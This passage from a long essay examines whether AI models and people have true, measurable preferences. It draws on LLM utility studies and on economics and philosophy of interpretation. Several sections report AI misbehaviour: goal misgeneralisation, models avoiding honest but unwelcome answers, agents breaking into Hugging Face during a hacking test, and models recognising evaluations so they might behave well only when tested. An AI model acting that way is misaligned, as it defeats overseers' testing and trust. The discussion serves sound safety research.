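Changes of wording seem to matter less for the overall pattern. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software work. The utilities for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it remained highly correlated throughout. However, utilities can be highly correlated across hundreds of outcomes even if many pairs with similar utilities switch order. If the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording adds an independent error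 with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every outcome, two wordings will have a correlation of about 0.92, but each will reverse about a third of the pairs whose true utilities differ by 0.2.

Telling the model who it is can have a much larger effect. In another part of the study, the researchers told a model in one short sentence that it was a particular politician, then fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for its answers as Donald Trump. So even very consistent answers may reveal the values of a character that the model is playing, and another prompt could bring out a different one. But developers train chatbots to play one character most of the time, and the utilities may describe that character well.

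A model's answers also depend on its beliefs. As Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, a model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. Each question leaves the model to assume what is already true, so two models with the same values could give different answers.

The forced choice creates another difficulty, because refusing to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If Croft is indifferent between two snacks, adding a dollar to one should make him choose it, but if he refuses to rank the lives of two strangers, adding a dollar to one side won't make him choose. A question that accepts only "A" or "B" will produce a ranking of the strangers anyway, and averaging over both orders of the options can't show whether a 50–50 result means indifference or refusal. If a model slightly favours one nationality in forced choices,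 this may also have no effect on its decisions when it is free to decline.

*Social Priors* (October 2026) avoids part of this problem. It lets models choose between two tasks or do neither, and sets the utility of opting out at zero. A task then has a negative utility if the model would rather not do it at all, which a choice between only the two tasks can't reveal.

### Making an option better

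If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether the preferences found by Mazeika and colleagues extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the original study and wrote three worse and three better variations of each. They called each set of seven a ladder. An invented example is a medicine that ranges from slightly easing a disease's symptoms to curing it. They kept 100 ladders whose order another AI model, GPT-5.5, could reliably reproduce.

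They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often as before. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which this held at every step of the ladder, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. "Reasoning" means the model could think through the question before answering.

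| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent these models are, and that reasoning matters more than size. The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns.

They note that this test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A ladder has six steps up, so if dips were independent, a model that went wrong at one step in twelve would pass about 59% of the time, as GPT-5.4 with reasoning did. Both this result and the 92% accuracy for GPT-4o are therefore compatible with a model that usually chooses in an orderly way but makes a fair number of exceptions. But the exceptions matter more for predicting new choices, because an observer who knows how a model ranks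 a treatment can't safely assume that it will rank a better one higher.

It remains unclear whether more capable models are more coherent. Wang and colleagues studied models from ten companies and found fewer cycles in the choices of the more capable ones, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. But a model can avoid cycles among a fixed set of options and still respond badly when one of them improves, so tests for cycles and tests of how models respond to improvements can produce different results.

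### Consistent spending

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide money between two goods at various prices. The tasks covered risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. They measured consistency with an index that equals 1 when the choices contain no wasteful cycle. Croft's contradictory purchases of rice and beans, which we could explain by allowing for 6.25% waste, would score 0.9375. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in similar experiments.

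The score is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because two goods and few budgets leave limited opportunities to be inconsistent. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its choices much less consistent.

Andrews proposes using such tests both to evaluate AI systems and to train them. A developer can generate any number of budgets and check the model's choices against each other without knowing the right answers. If the choices pass, Afriat's theorem implies that no other test of the same data could show that the model isn't maximising some utility function. Andrews suggests keeping the model's role the same within each set of questions, since there is no obvious reason why its choices as an economist should match its choices as a biotechnology expert.

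But passing the test doesn't show which utility function the model is maximising. A model that spends every budget on medicine for strangers and one that spends every budget on computing power for itself would both score a perfect 1. Andrews stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent and still have terrible aims. Training a model to be more consistent could make its values easier to infer, because more of its choices would fit a single function. It would also make a model with bad aims pursue them more reliably.

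Andrews suggests that once a model has passed, researchers could examine the whole set of beliefs and utilities compatible with its choices. For the model that always buys medicine, the set would include utility functions that give vastly different rankings of the ways to spend a budget a million times larger.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

People often exaggerate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, and models' answers to hypothetical questions may also not match what they do. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which different models professed almost identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them. Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them, and found no reliable effect.

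Wang and colleagues therefore made models carry out their choices. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times, such as alphabetizing 80 or 160 lists. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

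These are real choices, but they have more than one possible explanation. A model might choose 80 lists because something in it corresponds to a dislike of tedium, because it expects to make more mistakes in a longer list, or because it has learned to imitate people who would choose the shorter task. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, so their findings don't depend on which explanation is right. But the explanations predict different behaviour if, say, someone gives the model a tool that prevents mistakes.

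The experiment closest to ordinary work used tasks from 44 occupations. A model chose one of two tasks and began it. To save money, the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens, or about 200 words. The model had no information about this limit, so the limit couldn't have affected its choice. But the experiment can only show which tasks a model will start, and a model might skip steps or change its aim three hours into a task it chose.

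The models also agreed less about these tasks than about questions. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that the typical correlation between their rankings was 0.79 for types of question and between 0.5 and 0.6 for sectors of the economy. So how similar different companies' models appear depends partly on the options we give them.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares short tests with longer interactions more directly. It infers preferences from how language models behave in strategic interactions, then checks them against 15 short tests of choice, ten well established and five new. Its model of the interactions allows for several kinds of imperfection, including a tendency to repeat earlier actions and a limit on how far ahead the language model plans. These can't affect a single decision with nothing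 after it, so for the short tests the paper assumes only noisy choices and occasional random slips.

This is a sensible way to make the comparison, because a model that takes money now and loses a partner's cooperation later may be selfish or may have failed to look ahead. But if the account of the model's mistakes is wrong, the same values could look different in the two settings, or different values could look the same.

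### Goals that fit the training

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding some behaviour, which makes it more likely in future. The reward depends on what the system does in the situations that come up during training. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, a system would earn the same reward with either. Similarly, two very different rewards for room C both fitted Croft's behaviour while the door was locked. Croft already had his preferences when we started watching him, but training shapes the system, so identical rewards could produce systems that pursue different goals.

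For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the system often ignored the coin and ran to the end, though it could still get past the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system's behaviour in training had fitted "get the coin" and "go to the end" equally well.

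An obvious remedy is to move the coin during training, but moving it in only a few levels may not be enough. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand, a system that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training for a high average does little to correct this behaviour.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods that concentrate on the levels where a system falls furthest short of the best possible score. A system that ignores the coin scores nothing on a level where the coin has moved, so these methods train it more on such levels, however rare they are. In simple grid worlds, this made systems more likely to pursue the intended goal than training on randomly chosen levels did, although it didn't always succeed. It also requires a training program that can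 generate levels with the coin somewhere other than the end, because only those levels distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

It can be hard to identify a system's goal even after it has done something dramatic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. They could have been trying to steal the answers to the test or to find out how it would be scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged from the agents' written reasoning in its August report that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring.

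### Can testing settle the matter?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that ordinary use and testing will reveal enough about an AI's values. In his Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argues that companies and their customers roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's actions, and that these values are "constantly revealed in typical AI behaviors, and tested by trying them in unusual situations". Companies and customers also suffer most of the harm when a system misbehaves, so they have good reason to keep looking for problems. Hanson accepts that AIs might act strangely in unfamiliar situations or deceive people when they can get away with it. But human employees might do the same, and employers deal with this by testing them and by watching more closely when circumstances change quickly.

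Much of the evidence in this section supports Hanson. Langosco and colleagues exposed the wrong goal just by moving a coin. Researchers outside the big AI companies have found that models avoid giving unwelcome answers, and Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 running the models for their whole study. A tester can also put a thousand identical copies of an AI in slightly different situations, which no employer can do with a person. Hanson's argument is strong for any failure that testers can imagine and safely imitate.

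Nobody can safely set up the most consequential situations. To find out what an AI would do if it could take control of a power grid and nobody could stop it, for example, testers have to use a simulation. Suppose the AI behaves well in a thousand independent simulations. If the real situation were just like the simulated ones, we could be 95% confident that the chance of bad behaviour was below 0.3%. But if the AI can tell the difference, the results put no limit on what it will do in the real situation, because an AI that always behaves well and one that behaves well only during tests would both produce them.

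There is evidence that models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of the two. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People managed about 92%, and models have become much more capable since then. The ability to recognise tests removes the main reason for assuming that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, though it doesn't show that they behave differently.

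Hanson's comparison with employees also depends on how much harm one failure can do. A company can watch an AI in real use, where there is no simulation to recognise. If the AI cheats one customer in a thousand, someone will probably notice, and the company can correct it. This works because the situation recurs and each failure is small. A chance to seize control of something important might arise only once, and the people watching would learn the AI's values only after it had acted.

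## Whether there are true values for distant choices

We couldn't tell from Croft's past choices whether he would give up a third of his income for life to halve the risk of a catastrophe. This may be because he has a preference we can't observe, or because he doesn't have one yet. A hidden preference is like a coin that has landed under a cup, which we can lift to see the result, but if he has no preference yet, the coin hasn't been tossed and there is no result to find.

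The philosopher W. V. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky disagreed about a similar distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's example of a translator who hears a word in an unknown language whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that speakers would agree to it on exactly the same occasions either way. Chomsky replied that evidence doesn't single out one theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation is worse off than science because both translations would still fit even if we settled every physical fact, so there would be no fact about which one is correct.

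We can ask the same question about Croft. Suppose we knew everything about his brain, his history and how he would react to any offer. Would that settle whether he prefers the income or the lower risk? The answer depends partly on what a preference is. If those facts would settle it, a survey can get his preference wrong, and a better survey should come closer to it. If they wouldn't, two equally careful surveys might produce opposite results without either being wrong.

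### Preferences as patterns of choice

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that when economists say someone maximises utility, they are only describing what that person chooses. Economists' models, they say, make no claims about the brain, so discoveries about the brain can't refute them. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), Ken Binmore says it is a fallacy that people choose an option because it has more utility. In his view, we assign the option a higher utility because they choose it. Philosophers call this a behaviourist view of utility.

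Behaviourism is attractive partly because it keeps us from reading too much into a formula. The two formulas that fitted Croft's choice about a small coin flip differed enormously on a large one. A behaviourist would say that neither is "really" Croft's, except in the sense that one might correctly predict what he would do if offered the larger gamble.

Behaviourists can still say that people have preferences about some choices they never face. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. In the same way, if Croft would refuse to give up a third of his income no matter how someone presented the offer, behaviourists can say that he prefers to keep the income. But suppose he would accept after reading about a recent disaster and refuse after looking at his mortgage. On the behaviourist view, those two facts are all there is to know, and it makes no sense to ask which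 answer shows his true preference.

Binmore also follows Savage in restricting the standard theory to "small worlds", where the agent can think through every possible consequence in advance. Hardly anyone could do that for a decision about a global catastrophe, so we shouldn't assume that Croft's choices about catastrophes would fit any utility function.

People seem to have preferences about things nobody could choose, which is a difficulty for behaviourists. Croft may wish that his grandfather had died without pain, although no possible menu includes that option. Economists can reasonably ignore such wishes when predicting purchases, but that doesn't show that the wishes don't exist.

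### Preferences as states of mind

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman defines a preference as an overall comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On this mentalist view, preferences help to cause choices and can exist without them. For example, in a game where the other player moves last, Croft never gets to choose between the final results, but we still need his preferences about those results to explain his opening move.

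Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a similar position in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They argue that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. A doctor diagnoses measles from a patient's spots, but the disease is an infection that can be present before the spots appear. If the best explanation of people's choices refers to preferences and beliefs, Dietrich and List think we should accept that these are real, just as physicists accept particles they can't see.

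Dietrich and List have also developed a theory in which people value options for their properties. If Croft takes Jaffa Cakes over crisps because they are sweet, we can predict that he'll like an unfamiliar sweet biscuit. We can therefore learn something about his new choices from his reasons for past ones. De Font-Reaulx took the same approach to the value generalisation problem.

But even if preferences are states of mind, people may not have one for every pair of options. By Hausman's definition, forming a preference takes work, because Croft has to bring together everything he thinks is relevant. He may care about his income, his family and their safety without ever having compared a third of his income with a halved risk of catastrophe.

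Croft may be like someone who has a list of figures and hasn't added them up, but whose total is already fixed. His preference is fixed in the same way if his existing attitudes include how much weight he gives to each consideration. If they don't, he'll have to decide on the weights when he faces the choice, and until then he has no preference for us to discover. Mentalism is compatible with both possibilities, so we need evidence about how people arrive at their preferences.

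### Preferences made when someone asks

The psychologist Paul Slovic collected evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to answer a question, and that the method they use depends on the question. His best-known example comes from experiments he did with Sarah Lichtenstein. They offered people two bets that were worth the same on average:

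| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Bet B | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

People choosing between bets A and B picked each about equally often. But of those who chose bet A, 87% then asked for a higher price to sell bet B. This reversal is hard to explain as random error, because it mostly went in one direction. Slovic attributes it to people paying more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price, since both are amounts of money.

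Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people were willing to pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they showed six products to 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. A random procedure determined whether they had to buy something, so they had reason to answer honestly.

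The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For each of the six products, the top group's average offer was between two and three and a half times the bottom group's. But almost all the students ranked related products the same way, offering more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one.

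Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. The starting price is partly arbitrary, but people adjust sensibly from it. An observer who recorded only one student's prices could fit a good utility function to them without suspecting that a different number would have produced a different one. Consistent choices therefore don't prove that the person had those values before the questions began.

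Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the effect. In another of their experiments, students first listened to an unpleasant noise. The experimenters then asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When the students later named their prices for hearing the noise for various lengths of time, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

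Even whether something is good or bad can be partly unsettled. In a 2006 paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers described a test involving a poetry reading that Ariely planned to give. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to attend and others whether they would attend if Ariely paid them $2. After learning that the reading would be free, 35% of the first group wanted to go, compared with 8% of the second.

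Later studies suggest that these effects are less dependable than the original figures imply. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of irrelevant numbers in 2012. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and even the original experiments gave no evidence that the amount people would pay was unlimited.

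Another interpretation is that the students did have a definite value for the keyboard and the number distorted their answers, as a faulty scale can misreport a weight. We can measure a scale's fault with a known weight, but to measure this distortion we would need a question that we knew to be neutral. A question with no number in it is not necessarily neutral, because Slovic's bets show that asking for a price and asking for a choice can produce different answers.

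People have even less information and experience to guide them when a choice concerns a lifetime's income or the distant future. Someone who buys a keyboard can check the price in other shops and regret paying too much, but few people can practise giving up a third of their income for life. If a question can change the value people put on a keyboard, it could plausibly have a larger effect on the value they put on a much less familiar option.

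### Looking for preferences without the mistakes

Many behavioural economists hope to correct people's choices for bias and recover what they truly prefer. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this project in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists try to work out what the inner agent wants by removing the errors the shell adds.

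They discuss a customer called Joe who takes cake from a cafeteria counter if the cake is at the front, and fruit if the fruit is. To find Joe's true preference, we might imagine a version of him with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. But it's not obvious that this version would want the same thing regardless of which food was at the front. Joe knows what cake and fruit are, and he may feel more like eating whichever he sees first. That isn't an error of logic, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove the effect.

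Sugden and his colleagues conclude that economists have no psychological evidence for an inner agent with stable preferences. Economists have assumed that correcting people's mistakes would leave a consistent ranking, when it might leave two rankings or none. Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent to correct an obvious mistake. If Joe, who is allergic to nuts, chooses a cake because he hasn't read that it contains them, we know he would rather have chosen something else.

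Both points seem right, and together they suggest that correcting mistakes is most useful where a person already has a definite aim. Joe wants to avoid an allergic reaction, so we can count eating the nuts as an error. When he picks between cake and fruit, we have no similar aim to judge his choice against. The same problem affects Croft's decision about catastrophe. We can correct him if he thinks a third of his income is $100 a year, but we can't call his answer a mistake just because he would have answered differently if the question had been worded another way.

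### The best interpretation of a person

We could ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of a person, instead of looking for preferences inside their head or in a list of their choices. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about an ordinary man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what he believes, desires and means. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Lewis thought that beliefs and desires are whatever plays the role that everyday psychology gives them. Part of that role is to make people roughly reasonable, so that they mostly believe what their evidence supports and do what they think will get them what they want.

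Elliott compares assigning probabilities and utilities to measuring temperature. We can assign numbers to temperatures because some things are hotter than others, even though hot things don't contain numbers. Lewis similarly used probabilities and utilities to keep track of states in Karl's head and what they cause. The states are real, so this isn't behaviourism, but the numbers are our way of describing them.

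Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Lewis's project doesn't work with any existing version of decision theory, even though theorems like Savage's make the project look promising. In their view, each version either allows several interpretations, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter can't have.

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, also points out that the results that give us unique probabilities and utilities assume the agent has preferences between a very wide range of options. But ordinary people can act only on what is around them, and can't choose, for example, whether a fly dies on Alpha Centauri.

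### The bubble puzzle

Williams develops this point from a brief argument by Lewis. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The natural explanation is that he wants money and believes he lives in a normal world.

A bizarre explanation would also explain why Karl hits the seesaw. In it, he believes that everything is normal within a few hundred miles of him, inside his "bubble", and that nothing exists beyond it. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one.

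To see why the two explanations always lead to the same actions, we can pair each normal world with a world that is identical inside the bubble and empty outside it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Natural: probability | Natural: utility | Bizarre: probability | Bizarre: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits seesaw, normal world | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hits seesaw, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 10 |
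| Doesn't hit, normal world | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Doesn't hit, bubble world | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

On the natural interpretation, the expected utility of hitting the seesaw is (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0)/0.5, or 9.8. On the bizarre interpretation, we swap both the probabilities and the utilities within each pair, so we add up the same two products and get 9.8 again. Not hitting the seesaw is worth 0 in both cases.

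New evidence won't distinguish between the interpretations, because the two worlds in a pair look exactly the same to Karl, so any observation that rules out one also rules out the other. Williams proves more generally that if we change the probabilities and utilities within a pair or larger group of worlds that Karl can't tell apart, but keep the group's total probability and average utility the same, all of Karl's choices stay the same, whatever he learns.

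The problem is even more direct for distant values. Suppose Karl thinks that people on a planet he can never see or affect are equally likely to be happy or miserable. He might assign a utility of 5 to both cases, or 1,005 if they are happy and −995 if they are miserable. The average is 5 either way, so we can't tell from his actions whether he cares about them.

An obvious response is to imagine giving Karl some influence over the planet. Williams considers the possibility that God could offer someone a choice about almost anything. But Karl would have to tell God what he wanted, so his immediate action would still be something like speaking or pointing. We could then say that he values speaking in that way after hearing such an offer and has no interest in what happens to the planet. Croft's donation to charity raised a similar problem, because caring about the child and caring about the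 reports led to the same behaviour.

The size of the bubble depends on what we count as direct evidence and action. The bubble must include the stars if Karl directly observes them, but it shrinks to almost nothing if he directly observes only his own sensations. Williams thinks everyone has a bubble puzzle, but not everyone has the same one.

### A complication about causes

The swap in the table assumes evidential decision theory, in which an action's value depends on how good things would probably be given that the agent had taken it. In causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted, an action's value depends on what it would bring about, and facts the agent can't influence, such as whether the world is normal, are treated as a fixed background.

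Williams shows that the simple swap can then change an action's expected utility. In a variation on his example, a politician is deciding whether to announce a new tax. She thinks there is a 98% chance that the world is normal and a 2% chance that there is hellfire outside her bubble. In either case, she thinks she is equally likely to announce the tax or stay silent. In a normal world, announcing the tax has a utility of 3 and staying silent has a utility of 0. In the hellfire world, the utilities are −107 and −100. For a causal decision theorist, announcing the tax has an expected utility of 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (−107) = 0.8, and staying silent has an expected utility of −2, so she announces it.

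Suppose we swap only the two worlds in which she announces the tax, exchanging both their probabilities and their utilities. The overall chance of hellfire rises to 50%. Announcing the tax is now worth −52 and staying silent is worth −50, so she would stay silent under the new interpretation, which therefore no longer explains why she announces the tax.

But Williams also found a way to restore the puzzle. If we swap the two backgrounds in every world, including those where she stays silent, the expected utilities go back to 0.8 and −2. The politician is now almost certain that there is hellfire outside her bubble, but she makes the announcement anyway because we have also swapped how she feels about the two backgrounds. Causal decision theory therefore rules out only some of the bizarre interpretations.

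### Making people reasonable

If both interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about whether Karl believes in distant stars. Williams finds this conclusion astonishingly radical and looks for a way to avoid it. His answer, summarised in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), is that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational. This includes both structural rationality, which is being consistent and choosing suitable means to one's ends, and substantive rationality, which is responding well to reasons.

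Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives the example of Sally, who moves out of the way when somebody throws a rock at her. We could explain her action by saying that she wants the rock to hit her, thinks it is flying away from her, and believes that moving will magically make it turn back. But this gives her a belief that conflicts with what she sees and a pointless desire for pain. It is more reasonable to believe that the rock is coming and to want to avoid it, so that is the correct interpretation.

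The same test can solve the bubble puzzle. Karl's evidence gives him no good reason to think that the world stops a few hundred miles away, so saying that he believes it would make him out to be unreasonable. Williams accepts that people are sometimes unreasonable. When their behaviour makes sense only if they have a foolish belief or a cruel desire, the best interpretation will include it.

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers argues that Williams doesn't need such a strong assumption, because Williams already gives perception a definite content. Suppose Sally can see for 100 metres and can perceive that two things are one metre apart. If she can use this same idea of distance in thought, she can add up one-metre steps to think about something 200 metres away. We can then say what she believes about the world outside her bubble without first deciding what it would be reasonable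 for her to believe.

In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams doubts that this is enough. We can invent a strange relation that matches ordinary distance everywhere Sally and her ancestors have been, but differs elsewhere. He thinks perception gets its content from what it has the function of detecting, and Sally's eyes would have detected the strange relation just as well as the ordinary one. He accepts that a better theory of perception might solve the problem. Even then, we would still have to find out how much Sally cares about whatever is 200 metres away.

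Chalmers also doubts that being reasonable is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. It's hard to imagine someone who never draws even the simplest logical conclusions, but easy to imagine someone who is completely amoral and pursues their aims with perfect consistency. Williams can reply that such a person's actions would show that they were amoral, which works if they have had the opportunity to behave badly. But suppose a minor official has always been kind and would become a tyrant if he gained absolute power. Williams allows the interpreter to consider what an agent would do in "close possibilities", and absolute power may not be close. We would then choose the kinder interpretation because it is more reasonable, even though it wrongly predicts how the official would use absolute power.

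It is also unclear whose standards of reasonableness we should use. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different beliefs and desires would probably interpret the same person differently, even if all three tried to be charitable. Williams takes facts about rationality as a starting point, so in his theory the correct interpretation doesn't depend on who is interpreting. But this helps only if those facts are definite enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

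### Minds that work differently

Williams originally required each of an agent's basic beliefs and desires to correspond to a separate internal state. He wanted to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves exactly like a person but looks up every response in an enormous table. Most philosophers would say that Blockhead has no beliefs or desires.

Pautz (2021) argues that this requirement excludes too much. He imagines an early human whose experiences and behaviour are just like his twin's, but whose brain is a network that doesn't divide into separate beliefs. If you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you wouldn't notice any difference. Pautz finds it implausible that you would keep losing and regaining all your beliefs and desires.

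Williams accepts the objection. He now says that we should interpret each thinker in a way that suits its internal structure. He adds that he never meant to assume that octopuses, aliens or "future general AI" think in something like sentences. On this view, an AI could have beliefs and desires even if nobody can find a separate part of it for each one. But an AI that behaves like a person may still lack them, because its internal structure also matters.

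It may be much harder to say which interpretation of such a system is most rational. Williams says that to interpret an alien mind, we would need an account of how it works and what is rational for that kind of mind, and we don't have one ready. The same could be true of an AI whose thinking is very different from ours.

Pautz raises another difficulty, which especially affects unfamiliar options. He thinks that people without language couldn't believe that a heap contains exactly 6,483,074 grains of sand, whatever they saw or did. If so, they couldn't prefer that number to one grain more. Williams disagrees. He imagines a shepherd without language who remembers each sheep that enters a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh. He argues that, with a good enough memory, the shepherd could do the same with millions. Both allow that what someone can value depends on what they can think about.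 A person who has never come across the idea of a technology may therefore have no preference about it for us to find, even if they have many attitudes that will affect what they later think of it.

### When reasonable interpretations disagree

Williams's test works best when one interpretation is clearly more reasonable than the others. Beliefs about the void beyond Karl's bubble are an easy case, because his evidence counts against them. Pautz observes that Williams says less about what makes a desire reasonable, and suggests that experiences could help, since being in severe pain seems to give anyone a reason to want it to stop. But this doesn't settle how much income it is reasonable to give up to make a disaster less likely.

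Suppose that on one interpretation Croft would give up at most 25% of his income to halve the risk of catastrophe, and on another he would give up as much as 40%. Both interpretations fit everything he has done and would do in situations close to his own, and he is equally reasonable on both. Williams says that when several interpretations pass the test equally well, it is indeterminate which is correct. Croft would then have no definite preference about whether to give up a third of his income to halve the risk.

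Lewis would probably not have found this disturbing. According to Elliott, he thought that everyday psychology often gives no definite answer about rare or unusual cases, because people have no reason to settle a huge number of questions in advance when most will never come up. Croft's preference can also be indefinite about the price but definite about the outcome. On both interpretations he wants to avoid the catastrophe and would pay a tenth of his income to halve the risk, but wouldn't pay half his income.
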